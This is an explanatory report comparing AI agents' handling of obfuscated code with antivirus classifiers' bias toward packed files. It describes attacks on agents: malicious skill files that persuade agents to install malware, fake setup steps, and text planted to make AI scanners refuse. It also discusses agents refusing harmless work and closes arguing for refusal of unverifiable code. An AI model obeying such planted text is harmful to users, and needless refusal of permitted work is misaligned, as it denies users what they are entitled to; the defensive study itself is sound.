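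Verified identity is much stronger evidence than a claim in a prompt because it is hard to fake. But it doesn't show whether a particular file is safe, and a legitimate professional's agent can still run malware by mistake. It also doesn't eliminate false alarms, and Anthropic warns approved users that they may still encounter refusals and classifier blocks on work that their access level allows.

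### Malicious skill files in public collections

Whether an agent should be wary of obfuscation depends partly on how often attackers use it. Two surveys suggest that attackers usually don't use it in skill files.

In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 98,380 skills from two public registries in January 2026. They searched the code and instructions for suspicious patterns, which left 4,287 candidates. They then ran the candidates in isolation with fake passwords and keys for any malware to steal. Two researchers reviewed the skills that behaved suspiciously and confirmed 157 as malicious.

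Only 15 of the 157 skills (9.5%) used code obfuscation. The researchers also recorded behaviours that each skill's description did not mention. Of these, 47.2% were connections to undisclosed network addresses, 18.4% were actions that waited for some condition, and 11.0% were obfuscated code. Most of the malicious features were in the written instructions, not in the scripts. That makes sense for an attack that works by persuading an agent, because the agent has to be able to read it.

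One publisher produced 85 of the 157 skills, all from the same template, so the 9.5% partly reflects a single attacker's habits. Even if none of those 85 were obfuscated, at most 21% of the other 72 would be. The true share could also be higher because the researchers ran each skill for no more than 60 seconds at a time, and malware that hides its code may also be designed to act harmless during a test.

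Liu and colleagues report that obfuscation rises with sophistication, from 0% of basic skills to 7.4% of intermediate and 60% (six of ten) of advanced ones. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because there were so few advanced skills and because the paper defines basic skills as having no obfuscation and advanced ones as having some form of concealment.

*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, another public registry. Of these, 607 (86.3%) advertised a useful function but required the user or agent to first install other software, which was the malware. Two accounts had published 81% of the collection, so this too describes a few large campaigns and not attackers in general. Yang and colleagues used a similar disguise in their experiments.

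A check that looked only for obfuscation would have missed 142 of the 157 malicious skills in the first survey, or about 90%. The absence of obfuscation is therefore only weak evidence that a skill is harmless. If 1% of harmless skills were obfuscated, the likelihood ratio for an unobfuscated skill would be 90.4 / 99, or about 0.91, so finding no obfuscation would lower the odds that a skill is malicious by only about 9%.

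A positive result might not mean much either. Liu and colleagues do not report how many harmless skills contain obfuscated code. But with 15 confirmed cases among the malicious skills, just 16 among the other 98,000 or so would be enough to make an obfuscated skill more likely to be harmless. Since their search pattern for obfuscation included Base64, the real number is probably well above 16. (The calculation treats every unconfirmed skill as harmless, and the researchers say that they will have missed some malicious ones.)

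These figures may not apply to other kinds of software, because half of the known malicious npm updates in Wyss and colleagues' test were obfuscated.

Liu and colleagues recommend comparing what a skill does with what its description promises. They found at least one undocumented behaviour in 115 of the 157 malicious skills (73.2%), so this check would catch far more of them than a search for obfuscation. They argue that honest developers have no reason to hide features, but honest developers also write incomplete documentation, and the study does not measure how many harmless skills would fail this check.

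That matters because existing scanners already raise many false alarms. *MalSkillBench* tested them on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 popular ones that had passed ClawHub's own screening:

| Scanner | Malicious skills missed | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, with a language model | 1.6% | 23.4% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, with a language model | 7.3% | 36.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 13.4% | 15.5% |
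| Snyk Agent Scan | 71.3% | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal | 78.4% | 0.1% |

The first three scanners use language models to interpret the skill, and the last two look for more specific signs. A language model wrote most of the malicious skills in this test to cover a wide range of attacks, so the miss rates do not show how often the scanners miss malicious skills in circulation. VirusTotal missed only 12.1% of the 703 real malicious skills, because it recognises the kind of malware that most of them installed.

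Guo, Jia and colleagues attribute the language models' false alarms to harmless skills that install helper programs, run commands or ask for access tokens. Skills ordinarily do these things, and the malicious ones did them too. A scanner or agent that treated every installation request as suspicious would be reacting to a surface sign, as would one that flagged all Base64. To tell a fake requirement from a real one, it would have to check where the software comes from and what it does.

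### Refusals that do not prevent harm

According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed in August 2026 that Claude Code could refuse to run an unfamiliar program and yet run other untrusted code from the same source. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, agrees with Rehberger that agents that might encounter an attacker's material should run in an isolated environment, which limits the damage even when the agent refuses the wrong thing.

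Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers*, a report from June 2026, describes malware that carried inert text apparently meant to make AI scanners refuse to analyse it. Refusal would be the right outcome for an agent deciding whether to run such a file, even if alarming words were the only reason for it. But if a scanner refuses, the file goes unexamined, and the malware may get through if the surrounding software treats a missing verdict as a pass. Socket notes that conventional checks still work, since they do not rely on a language model to read the file. A security team can also have a person review every file that a model refuses to analyse, although some of those files will be harmless and only contain alarming text.

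## Antivirus classifiers that learned to detect packing

Antivirus companies faced a similar problem years before anyone used language models to judge code. Many of their products include a static classifier, a program trained on labelled examples to sort files into malicious and benign without running them. It uses features such as the file's size, its text strings and the system functions it refers to. Packing hides much of this information and leaves traces of its own, so a classifier can score well by recognising packing without learning much about malware.

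### How common packing is

Estimates of how common packing is differ widely. The figures given earlier from Aghakhani and colleagues, 75% of malicious files and up to 50% of benign ones, describe Windows programs that one antivirus vendor received from customers between 2015 and 2018. *Exploring the Long Tail of (Malicious) Software Downloads* (Rahbarinia, Balduzzi and Perdisci) found a much smaller difference between the packing rates of malicious and benign files in about 3 million downloads from 2014. *Assessing the Impact of Packing on Machine Learning-Based Malware Detection and Classification* (Gibert, Totosis and colleagues, 2024) also found a much smaller difference, in a research collection from 2019 and 2020. *Unpacking Packed Malware* (Vigna, 2017) reported a larger difference.

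The table applies the likelihood-ratio rule to these figures. The last column assumes that 10% of all files are malicious.

| Source | Malicious files packed | Benign files packed | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a packed file is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aghakhani and colleagues | 75% | up to 50% | 1.5 | 14% |
| Rahbarinia and colleagues | 58% | 54% | 1.07 | 11% |
| Gibert and colleagues | 62% | 52% | 1.18 | 12% |
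| Vigna | 37% | 6% | 6.2 | 41% |

On the first three estimates, a packed file is about as likely to be malicious as a file picked at random. On Vigna's ratio, packing is a useful clue, but most packed files would still be harmless.

The estimates differ partly because the researchers counted different things. Vigna counted files that unpacked themselves while running. Rahbarinia and colleagues counted files made with known packing tools, including Inno Setup, which builds ordinary installers. They could label only about 12% of the files as clearly malicious or benign, so their ratio may not hold for the rest.

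Packing used to be much stronger evidence of malware. Szappanos reported in *Exepacker blacklisting* (2007) that 685 of the 739 files on the WildList, a list of malware in circulation, were packed, while known packers turned up in fewer than 0.2% of 2.9 million clean files. Those figures imply that malware was hundreds of times as likely as clean files to be packed, although the clean collection may have included files that weren't programs.

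*Analysis of Machine Learning Approaches to Packing Detection* (Bertrand Van Ouytsel, Given-Wilson and colleagues, 2021) cites the WildList for the claim that 92% of packed programs hide harmful behaviour, but it seems to have reversed the statistic. The WildList contains only malware, so it can show what share of malware is packed but not what share of packed programs are malware.

Knowing which packer someone used on a file can be more informative about whether it is malicious than knowing that it is packed. In the dataset Aghakhani and colleagues built for their experiments, signatures of the packer MPRESS appeared in 955 malicious files and only 3 benign ones. UPX appeared in 6.5% of the packed malicious files and 8.1% of the packed benign ones, so its presence there was slight evidence that a packed file was benign.

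### Packing harmless files

In 2013, Lakshman Nataraj tested how antivirus engines respond to packing itself. Balzarotti and Vigna (2018), in *When Malware Is Packing Heat*, summarise the experiment. Nataraj took 7,983 harmless Windows system files, packed them with four packers and uploaded the 16,663 resulting files to VirusTotal, a website that scans each file with dozens of engines. None of the engines had flagged the original files. These are the shares of packed files that at least ten engines flagged:

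| Packer | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| UPX | 0% |
| BEP | 72.78% |
| NsPack | 98.72% |
| Upack | 99.88% |

Packing was the only thing that had changed, so it must have caused the detections. But the engines did not treat all packers alike.

Szappanos, who worked for the antivirus company VirusBuster, gives a likely reason, which is that the company blocked some packers on purpose. It didn't block UPX, because many legitimate programs used it. It did consider blocking packers such as UPack and NsPack, which were publicly available but appeared mostly in malware. Several other companies also blocked packers. If they blocked similar ones, Nataraj's results reflect deliberate policy at least as much as anything the engines had learned.

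That policy was defensible in 2007. VirusBuster's packer rules caught 20,000 samples in one quarter, most of which it would otherwise have missed, and fewer than a dozen users complained about false alarms. But a rule like this produces more false alarms as more legitimate developers pack their software.

Szappanos had already objected to tests like Nataraj's, arguing that anyone can create thousands of false positives by packing innocent files that real users would never come across. This is a good reason not to treat 99.88% as the false positive rate that users experience. But the test still shows what the engines were responding to, and some developers do sell software protected with commercial packers.

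In later tests, antivirus engines flagged harmless programs that had been packed. Vigna packed ten such programs with Obsidium, and on average 25% of the 64 engines on VirusTotal flagged each one. Aghakhani and colleagues packed 613 programs from a fresh installation of Windows 10 with Themida, and more than ten engines flagged 564 of them (92%). VirusBuster had counted Themida among the packers it would not block. Vigna warns that VirusTotal does not run engines in their most effective configuration, so the products might do better on a customer's computer.

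These tests don't show whether the engines could still recognise malware after packing, so in February 2019 Aghakhani and colleagues uploaded 6,000 benign and 6,000 malicious files packed with each of ten packers. They examined the verdicts of six engines publicly described as applying machine learning to static features. Depending on the engine and packer, these flagged 67% to 92% of the benign files. For each engine and packer, the rate for malicious files was within two percentage points of the rate for benign ones. With Themida, for example, one engine flagged 79.2% of the benign files and 78.4% of the malicious ones. A "malicious" verdict on a packed file was therefore almost no evidence that the file was malicious. UPX was no longer an exception, since the engines flagged 67% to 86% of the benign files packed with it.

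### The same test with unpacked malware

Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) provide data for all four cells of the two-by-two in *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge*. They packed a test set of about 80,000 files with UPX and compared six detectors' verdicts before and after. Two were classifiers they had trained on raw bytes. One uses short byte sequences, called n-grams, and the other, MalConv, is a neural network. The other four detectors were commercial antivirus products not advertised as relying mainly on machine learning. The table gives the shares of files flagged as malicious, with effects calculated from the published rates.

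| Detector | Malicious, original | Malicious, UPX | Benign, original | Benign, UPX | Harm effect | Surface effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-grams | 98.7% | 95.0% | 7.9% | 25.2% | 80 points | 7 points |
| MalConv | 97.2% | 92.2% | 9.3% | 31.9% | 74 points | 9 points |
| Product 1 | 99.5% | 60.8% | 5.7% | 3.0% | 76 points | −21 points |
| Product 2 | 64.9% | 56.5% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 60 points | −4 points |
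| Product 3 | 80.5% | 57.6% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 68 points | −12 points |
| Product 4 | 91.9% | 95.2% | 6.2% | 6.6% | 87 points | 2 points |

Packing files with UPX roughly tripled the trained classifiers' false alarms. Its main effect on three of the commercial products was to make them miss malware. Product 4 was almost unaffected, probably because it can unpack UPX before classifying a file.

The harm effects are large for every detector, a much better result than for the six engines on VirusTotal. UPX is one of the simplest packers, though, and some files in the "original" columns may already have been packed. Fleshman and colleagues attribute the classifiers' false alarms to training data in which most packed files were malicious.

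### How the training data create the bias

Aghakhani and colleagues tested that explanation by training classifiers on different mixtures of files. Their main dataset contains 4,396 unpacked benign, 12,647 packed benign and 33,681 packed malicious programs. They also ran all these programs through nine packers to create a second dataset, for which they knew exactly who had packed each program and how. Most of the published results come from a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees.

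In the simplest experiment, all of the malicious training files were packed and none of the benign ones were. The classifier then flagged 2.6% of new unpacked benign files but 23.4% of new packed benign files, so it had partly learned to treat packing as a sign of malware.

The dataset has no unpacked malware, so this experiment can't show whether the classifier would also have missed malicious files that weren't packed. The researchers had found 5,752 malicious files that appeared to be unpacked, but discarded them because 18 of the 20 they checked by hand were packed.

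An earlier experiment, which Balzarotti and Vigna describe, shows how the bias grows. The classifier trained on 5,173 malicious files and 5,173 unpacked benign ones. Only the share of malicious files that were packed changed:

| Malicious training files that were packed | Overall accuracy | False positives on packed benign files |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.6% | 7.0% |
| 5% | 93.8% | 20.0% |
| 50% | 94.5% | 35.4% |
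| 95% | 96.1% | 49.7% |
| 100% | 96.8% | 52.5% |

Adding just 258 packed malicious files nearly tripled the false positives. The most biased classifier had the highest overall accuracy, because packing separated the malicious and benign files almost perfectly in that case, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have chosen it.

Classifiers can also learn to recognise particular packers. Aghakhani and colleagues trained one to identify which of nine packers had been used on each file, and its precision and recall were 99.99% for every packer. They then trained malware classifiers on data in which benign files used only four "good" packers and malicious files used only the other five "bad" ones, and swapped the two groups for the test. Across all the ways of dividing the packers, accuracy ranged from 0.01% to 12.57%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, because the classifiers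 relied on the packer and made little use of the program inside.

Gibert and colleagues repeated this experiment with different packers and five newer or different types of classifier. LightGBM, which is built from decision trees, passed all the malware packed with UPX when UPX was a "good" packer and flagged every harmless file packed with Hyperion when Hyperion was a "bad" one. One image-based classifier passed 71% of the harmless Hyperion files. Gibert and colleagues also found that classifiers trained on packed harmless files but no packed malware learned the opposite bias, treating packing as a sign that a file was safe.

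Classifiers can raise false alarms on packed files even without biased training examples. In another of their experiments, the training data contained no packed files, so the classifier could not have learned to associate packing with malware. LightGBM still flagged 27% of benign files packed with UPX and 100% of those packed with Hyperion, compared with 0.3% of unpacked benign files. Apparently, a classifier can label a file malicious just because it looks unlike anything in its training data. Training on equal numbers of packed and unpacked files, both benign and malicious, lowered the false alarm rate to 12% for UPX but only to 98% for Hyperion.

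### What packed files still reveal

Aghakhani and colleagues found, to their surprise, that packing leaves enough information in a file for a classifier to help distinguish malware from benign files. If packing destroyed all the useful information, adding packed benign files to the training data would only replace false alarms with misses. When they raised the packed share of the benign training files from 0% to 100%, using files from the nine known packers, the false positive rate on packed files fell from 99.76% to 16.03%. A classifier trained only on packed files had a false positive rate of 12.24% on the whole test set and missed 11.16% of the malware.

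The starting figure of 99.76% is much higher than the 23.4% in the first experiment, probably because the malicious training files and the benign test files now used the same nine packers. The classifier had seen those packers only on malware and had learned to recognise them.

Training on packed files also made the classifier flag more harmless unpacked files as malware. In a version of the experiment that used files as the researchers had found them, the false positive rate on unpacked files rose from 3.18% to 16.24% as the share of unpacked benign files in the training data fell to zero.

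To rule out that the classifier was still recognising packers, the researchers trained and tested it on one packer at a time. False positive rates ranged from 3.5% to 9.9%, and miss rates from 2.7% to 8.9%. Since every file in each test had the same packer, the classifier must have used something that survived packing.

The features that survived packing had little to do with a program's behaviour. UPX keeps one imported function from each software library that the original program used. Themida preserves the Rich header, a record of the tools that built the program, and a classifier using only this record reached 89% accuracy. The declared size of a program's initial data was also an important feature. It was larger in malicious files than in benign ones with some packers and smaller with others, so it can't represent anything consistently harmful. *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning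 in Malware Classification* (2023) similarly suggests that raw byte sequences may act like signatures for packed files.

Clues of this kind often fail with an unfamiliar packer. The researchers trained on eight packers and tested on the ninth, repeating this for each one. For six packers, the false positive rate was between 5% and 17%. For the other three it was much higher:

| Packer left out of training | False positive rate | Miss rate |
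|---|---|---|
| tElock | 43.65% | 2.02% |
| PECompact | 47.49% | 2.14% |
| kkrunchy | 83.06% | 2.50% |

The classifier relied heavily on traces of embedded installation archives, which were more common in benign files. Few of the files that tElock and PECompact could pack contained such archives. The packer kkrunchy removes version information, which the classifier also relied on. Without these signs that a file was benign, the classifier labeled many harmless files as malicious.

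Unfamiliar packing can also lead to missed malware instead of false alarms. When the researchers trained the classifier on all nine packers and tested it on packed files from real use, it flagged only 7% of the benign files but missed about 42% of the malicious ones. Malware authors often write their own packers, so this test is probably closer to what an antivirus product encounters.

For the hardest case, Aghakhani and colleagues wrote a packer that encrypts the entire program. A classifier trained on the packed files still reached 72.67% accuracy, mainly because the benign programs in the dataset tended to be larger and encryption does not hide size. Accuracy fell to 56.85% without file size and entropy (a measure of how random the bytes look), and to 50%, the same as guessing, after the researchers also corrected a bias in how they had selected the other features.

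Aghakhani and colleagues conclude that a classifier then has "no choice" but to call every such file malicious. That doesn't follow, because the right call still depends on the base rate and on how much harm each kind of error does, and an antivirus product can also send the file for dynamic analysis. They themselves recommend combining static and dynamic analysis.

Unpacking a file before classifying it can also help. In *Semantic Validation of Packer Identification Tools* (2026), two categories of malware packed with NSPack looked alike to a classifier. Identifying packers more accurately led to better unpacking, and several classifiers then categorized malware more accurately. Because the task was to tell kinds of malware apart, this is only indirect evidence about false alarms on harmless files.

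### Scanner verdicts as training labels

Checking millions of files by hand is impractical, so researchers often take a classifier's training labels from VirusTotal, for instance by calling a file malicious if enough antivirus engines flag it. If the engines flag packed files whatever they contain, harmless packed files are labelled as malware in the training data, and the new classifier learns to make the same mistake.

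An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. A collection contains 1,000 malicious files, 750 of them packed, and 1,000 benign files, 500 of them packed. The true likelihood ratio for packing is 1.5. Suppose the engines label everything correctly except that they call 80% of the packed benign files malicious, a rate typical of the six engines in the 2019 test. The labels change as follows:

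| | Packed | Unpacked | Share packed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled malicious | 1,150 | 250 | 82% |
| Labelled benign | 100 | 500 | 17% |

The ratio now appears to be 4.9. A classifier trained on these labels would treat packing as much stronger evidence of malware than it is. If the researchers also took their test labels from the engines, they would count the resulting false alarms as correct detections, and the classifier would look accurate. If its verdicts then helped label the next collection, the error could continue there.

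Using several engines does not solve the problem if they share the bias. In Nataraj's test, requiring ten detections would still have mislabelled nearly every file packed with Upack. Aghakhani and colleagues call the result an "endless loop" of polluted datasets. They demonstrated the conditions for this loop, but they did not measure how many published datasets contain these errors, and they did not trace one error through successive classifiers.

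Their review of 30 papers on static malware detection suggests that few researchers checked for it. Ten papers did not mention packing or obfuscation, and ten worked only on unpacked programs. Seven reported good results whether or not files were packed, but did not discuss whether packing had biased their data. Only three focused on packed programs.

Labeling errors may also skew the estimates of how common packing is. Rahbarinia and colleagues called a file malicious if any of ten trusted engines flagged it. If those engines flagged some harmless files because they were packed, those files were counted as malicious, and the true likelihood ratio would be even lower than 1.07.

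Aghakhani and colleagues reduced the risk in their own data by keeping only files on which VirusTotal, the vendor and, where available, an existing research dataset agreed. They discarded 4,113 files because these sources disagreed. Some of those files may have been harmless packed programs that VirusTotal's engines had flagged. If so, the remaining benign files were easier to classify than those in real use.

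### Compiler traces and certificates

In *Beyond the Wrapper* (May 2026), Mohammed and Zhang looked more closely at which features such classifiers use. They trained a neural network on the dataset from Aghakhani and colleagues, then applied TRUSTEE, a tool that imitates a classifier with a small decision tree so that people can see which features matter. Each training set had 4,396 packed malicious files and 4,396 benign ones, and the packed share of the benign files rose from 0% to 100% over six experiments. Security experts helped examine the most important features by hand.

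At least 85% of those features had nothing to do with malicious behaviour. When none of the benign files were packed, the top feature in four of the five runs was the text string "QQSV", a by-product of how some compilers translate ordinary programs into machine code. Packing usually hides this string, which appeared in 69% of the unpacked benign files and about 8% of the packed malicious ones, so the classifier was in effect detecting whether a file was unpacked.

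Adding packed benign files made this shortcut less useful, but the classifier then mostly relied on another. Fragments of digital certificates, which help identify a program's publisher, became the most important features and remained so when every file was packed. When 80% of the benign files were packed, one fragment appeared in 70% of the packed benign files, 62% of the unpacked benign files and 5% of the malicious files. Balancing the training data for packing therefore did not make the classifier learn how programs behave.

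Some of the study's broader conclusions are less secure. Mohammed and Zhang report that a second type of classifier relied on similar features. But for the experiment without packed benign files, the published importance scores for the two classifiers are identical in all five runs, which looks like a copying error. On a different dataset, the imitation tree depended entirely on one feature in two of the three runs, and a different feature each time, so it may be a poor copy of the classifier.

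A valid certificate is evidence about who published a file, so relying on certificates can be reasonable. But fragments of certificate data don't show that a certificate is valid, and how useful they are depends on where the files come from. In the 2014 downloads that Rahbarinia and colleagues studied, 66% of the malicious files carried a valid signature, compared with 31% of the benign ones. Much of that malware was adware or bundled with other software, and under 2% of the bots and banking malware were signed. A classifier that had learned from the later dataset to trust certificates would probably have labeled many of the malicious downloads benign.

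## How malware authors adapted, and how far the comparison holds

A detector that treats packing as a warning sign raises false alarms on harmless files. Malware authors can also change their packing to avoid detection, and they have done so for about twenty years.

### Avoiding the known signs

Compressed and encrypted data looks random, so many tools test for packing by measuring entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

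Here pᵢ is the share of a file's bytes that have the value i. H is 0 if every byte is the same and 8 if all 256 possible values are equally common. Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues report in *Prevalence and Impact of Low-Entropy Packing Schemes in the Malware Ecosystem* that ordinary machine code averages about 6.2. Popular tools flag a file as possibly packed when H reaches about 7.

Some malware authors responded by packing their programs in ways that kept entropy low. Researchers had noticed this in the Zeus malware family by 2012 but considered it rare. To find out how common it was, Mantovani and colleagues collected 50,000 malicious Windows programs from 2013 to 2019, all with entropy below 7. They ran each program and watched for code that it wrote to memory and then executed. Of the 46,295 programs that ran properly, 31.5% used low-entropy packing. Another 11.6% contained ordinary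 high-entropy packed code in places that common checks overlook.

Static tools did poorly on these files. PEiD, which looks for the signatures of known packers, reported packing in 2.6% of the packed programs and 13.1% of the unpacked ones, so a program it flagged was less likely to be packed than one it didn't. The researchers also trained classifiers on the features proposed in 15 earlier papers. A random forest missed 27% to 33% of the packed programs. A neural network missed 12% to 16%, but it also misclassified 6% to 7% of the unpacked programs as packed.

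These are errors in detecting packing, not in detecting malware. The study included only files that more than 20 antivirus engines had flagged, so all of these programs were eventually detected despite their low entropy. The 31.5% figure covers only low-entropy malware, and the share among all malware could be quite different.

Malware authors also moved away from packers that antivirus products recognised. Szappanos describes how the people who wrote Bagle, a family of worms, modified a public packer until it was effectively their own. In March 2006 they switched to a commercial packer that legitimate software also used, and repacked the malware about every five minutes, so a signature for one copy was out of date before customers received it.

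It is harder to say how far malware as a whole shifted to custom packers. In *SoK*, Ugarte-Pedrero, Balzarotti and colleagues cite earlier reports that 35% of packed malware used packing routines written by its own author. In their data from a public malware analysis service, known packers appeared in 15.0% of samples in 2007, 15.3% in 2012 and 1.25% in 2013. They suggest that either malware authors had switched to custom packers or the list of known packers was out of date. An outdated list seems more likely to explain most of the drop, because the rate had not been declining steadily before it fell by more than 90% in one year.

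The custom packers that Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues studied were usually more complex than those sold or given away to the public. 7% had the simplest design, compared with 25% of the public ones. But custom packers did not become more complex between 2007 and 2014, even though more sophisticated methods were available. The researchers suspect that moderately complex packing was already enough to defeat automated scanners.

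Malware authors can now buy custom packing as a service. Sophos' *Inside Shanya, a packer-as-a-service fueling modern attacks* describes an advert from late 2024 that promised each customer a "(relatively) unique" wrapper with its own encryption. Ransomware groups were using Shanya in 2025. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that customers of a similar service, HeartCrypt, packed over 2,000 malicious payloads from roughly 45 malware families in eight months.

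Custom packing can become a warning sign. VirusBuster blocked packers it had seen only in malware and never had a false positive from doing so. A packer that only criminals use is far better evidence of malice than packing in general. But analysts have to find that packer first, and each discovery is less useful when a seller gives every customer a different one.

### Looking like harmless software

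Attackers can also add material that makes malware look harmless. In 2019 the security company Skylight Cyber found that CylancePROTECT, a commercial antivirus product based on machine learning, strongly favoured a popular video game. The researchers added material from the game to 384 malicious programs, and the product missed almost 90% of them, according to SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance’s AI-based AV solution*. One hacking tool's score rose from −852 to +999 on the product's scale, which runs from −1000 (most malicious) to +1000 (most benign).

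Cylance's developers had whitelisted some of the game's files, perhaps to prevent false alarms. Aghakhani and colleagues point out that games are often heavily packed and obfuscated, so a static engine must either favour them or flag many of them by mistake. The whitelist seems to have made it possible for malware to evade detection.

Cylance disputed the researchers' description of the flaw as a "universal bypass", saying that it affected one component of the product in certain circumstances. The company's tests found that the bypass worked 50% of the time, according to *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a note from the CERT Coordination Center, which publishes warnings about software flaws. Cylance removed the features that were easiest to manipulate and added checks for tampering. The center thought that the remaining features would almost certainly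 still allow similar attacks.

Some attackers need very little suspicious code, because they use legitimate tools already on the computer. Windows has programs for scheduling tasks, changing settings and running other code, and many carry Microsoft's signature. In *Survivalism*, Barr-Smith, Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues searched about 16 million reports of program behavior and found that such tools were used by 9.41% of ordinary malware on average, 26.26% of malware from advanced and often state-backed groups, and 2.05% of benign programs.

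These figures give a likelihood ratio of about 4.6 for ordinary malware, so a program's use of these tools is a better clue to malware than packing is, by most of the earlier estimates. But if 10% of programs were malicious, blocking every program that used these tools would still stop about two harmless programs for each malicious one.

The study measures how common the practice is, but provides less evidence that attackers have shifted towards it. Its main example of a change over time is Turla, a state-backed group whose 2018 malware used more of these tools than its 2014 malware. CrowdStrike, a security company, reports that 62% of its detections in the last quarter of 2021 involved no malware. The figure is consistent with a shift, but it covers a single quarter from one vendor and includes attacks with stolen passwords.

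### Unpacking, running and watching

Antivirus companies had reasons to keep using surface signs even though attackers could change them. Szappanos estimated that 20 packer rules detected about 60,000 samples in a large collection, while VirusBuster needed 140,000 specific definitions to detect 240,000 samples. Without the packer rules, about 14% of new samples would have gone undetected. He considered blocking by packer "not even a proper solution", but the company lacked the staff to write an unpacker for everything.

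The more direct approach is to unpack a file before judging it. An antivirus engine can run the file's own unpacking routine in an emulator, which imitates a computer in software. This works on some unfamiliar packers but makes the code run at least a couple of times slower. Dedicated unpackers are much faster, but small changes to a packer can defeat them. Szappanos found that malware authors switched to a more complicated packer whenever antivirus companies learned to handle the old one.

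Many general-purpose unpackers also assume that the original program appears in the last layer the packer reveals. This was untrue of 14% of the custom-packed samples that Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues studied, so an unpacker could stop at the wrong place and pass on the packer's code for analysis instead of the original program.

Dynamic analysis doesn't require recovering readable code, but it takes a lot of computing time. Mantovani and colleagues let each program run for up to 40 minutes and still discarded 3,705 of the 50,000 (7%) because they did too little to be judged reliably. Around that time, VirusTotal received more than 680,000 new samples a day, according to Aghakhani and colleagues. Running each one for 40 minutes would take about 19,000 virtual machines running continuously. Many programs finish sooner, and a company can test only the files it finds suspicious, but the calculation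 shows why vendors wanted classifiers that never run the file.

A test machine may also lack what the malware looks for, such as a particular company's software. The seller in Sophos's report advertised that its packed programs would not run in sandboxes, the isolated environments used for these tests. An uneventful run is therefore weaker evidence of a program's safety than it appears.

Antivirus products can also inspect a script when it runs, because the computer needs a usable version however many times an attacker has encoded it. On Windows, the program running the script can pass the decoded text to an antivirus product through the Antimalware Scan Interface (AMSI). The product has to judge the text quickly, and it receives the text this way only if the program uses AMSI. The seller in Sophos's report also claimed to get past AMSI.

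Barr-Smith and colleagues tested ten antivirus products against six ways of using Windows tools to launch malicious code. The products detected 4 of the 60 attacks. Nine months after the researchers reported the problem, the products detected 25. Windows Defender, which uses AMSI, went from detecting two of the six to detecting all six, although the test does not show how much AMSI contributed. The researchers then changed the malicious code but launched it in the same way, and 19 of the 25 blocked attacks succeeded. Most of the new detections evidently depended on the particular code rather than the misuse of the tool. Some vendors said that stricter rules would cause too many false alarms, because administrators use the same tools every day.

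Skill files show a similar contrast between appearance and behaviour. *Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, July 2026) reported that rewriting malicious skills cut the best static scanner's detection rate from 99% to 10%. The rate for the paper's own detector, which monitors what a skill does as it runs, held at about 87%.

### Where agents resemble antivirus classifiers

Language models can have the same weakness as these classifiers. GPT-4.1 flagged most obfuscated harmless packages, much as antivirus engines flagged packed harmless files. An agent in the *RedCode* tests almost stopped refusing to fetch harmful pages once their addresses no longer contained alarming words. In both fields, attackers can often remove such warning signs without making the attack less harmful.

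The comparison is weaker as an explanation of why models behave this way. Aghakhani and colleagues identified the cause of a classifier's errors by changing the mix of packed and unpacked files in its training data and seeing the errors change. None of the agent experiments described earlier varied the training data like this. An agent might have learned from examples that encoded text is usually harmful, or it might refuse because it was instructed to be careful with anything it cannot check.

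False signs of safety can also mislead agents. Gemini CLI usually accepted attack commands presented as routine setup steps, similar to the effect of the game material on Cylance's product. But a language model can also treat reassurance as a warning sign. In the *RedCode* tests, an introduction encouraging the agent to run risky code made it refuse more often. A classifier like Cylance's is easier to manipulate in this respect, because its output doesn't depend on why someone might have added a feature.

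### What an agent can do that a classifier cannot

A static classifier has to score the file it receives, but an agent can first decode the file, check where it came from, or run it in a sandbox. Antivirus companies can do these things too, but they have to handle hundreds of thousands of files a day. An agent with one script to run can spend more time on dynamic analysis, and forty minutes in a virtual machine may be worthwhile if the script will have access to a company's customer records.

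The limits of dynamic analysis still apply, however. Malware that appears harmless in an antivirus company's sandbox can also appear harmless in an agent's. The agent's sandbox also has to be properly isolated. The trial run in *V³AST-Bench* was not, and it put junk files in the user's real workspace.

An agent can also use the task the user assigned as context. This matters most when a program uses legitimate tools, because inspecting the file then helps little. If a program schedules a job to run every night, an antivirus engine detects an ordinary Windows tool working as designed. An agent can check whether the job fits the user's request, which it would if the user had asked for nightly backups but not if the user had asked for a spelling correction. Barr-Smith and colleagues found that both malicious and benign programs used these tools most often to run other code, so the purpose of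 a command is often more informative than the command itself.

Agents don't always use this advantage. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, agents meant to run a project's tests often ran data-stealing code as well. An attacker can also make a harmful step look like part of the task, as with the false setup steps. Comparing an action with the task helps only if the agent relies on what the user asked for, not on what a downloaded file describes as necessary.

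If the task doesn't make clear whether an obfuscated program is safe, the agent can ask the user. Someone who wrote the program or bought it from a known supplier can settle the question quickly, but a user who found it on the internet may know no more than the agent, so their permission to run it would be poor evidence that it is safe.

A mistaken refusal, like a mistaken antivirus detection, denies the user something useful, but it can be harder to correct. An antivirus company can fix a false positive for all its customers by adding the program to a list of exceptions. VirusBuster needed only a couple of dozen exceptions and usually fixed each false alarm within a day. An agent's refusal depends on the wording, the task and sometimes chance, so there may be no single error to correct.

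A refusal may also prevent less harm than an antivirus block. Antivirus software that quarantines a file stops the user from opening it, but an agent that declines to run a file usually leaves it in place. The user can still run it by hand, perhaps without the inspection that a more helpful agent would have done first.

### Should an agent refuse code it cannot read?

The case for refusing does not depend on obfuscation being a sign of malice. An agent often has the user's permissions, so a malicious script can delete files or send out passwords before anyone notices. If the agent can't tell what a script will do, it can't honestly claim to have checked it, and the user may be relying on that check. Honest developers can often supply a readable version, which attackers have good reason to withhold. On this view, an agent should not run code it can't verify, even if most such code is harmless.

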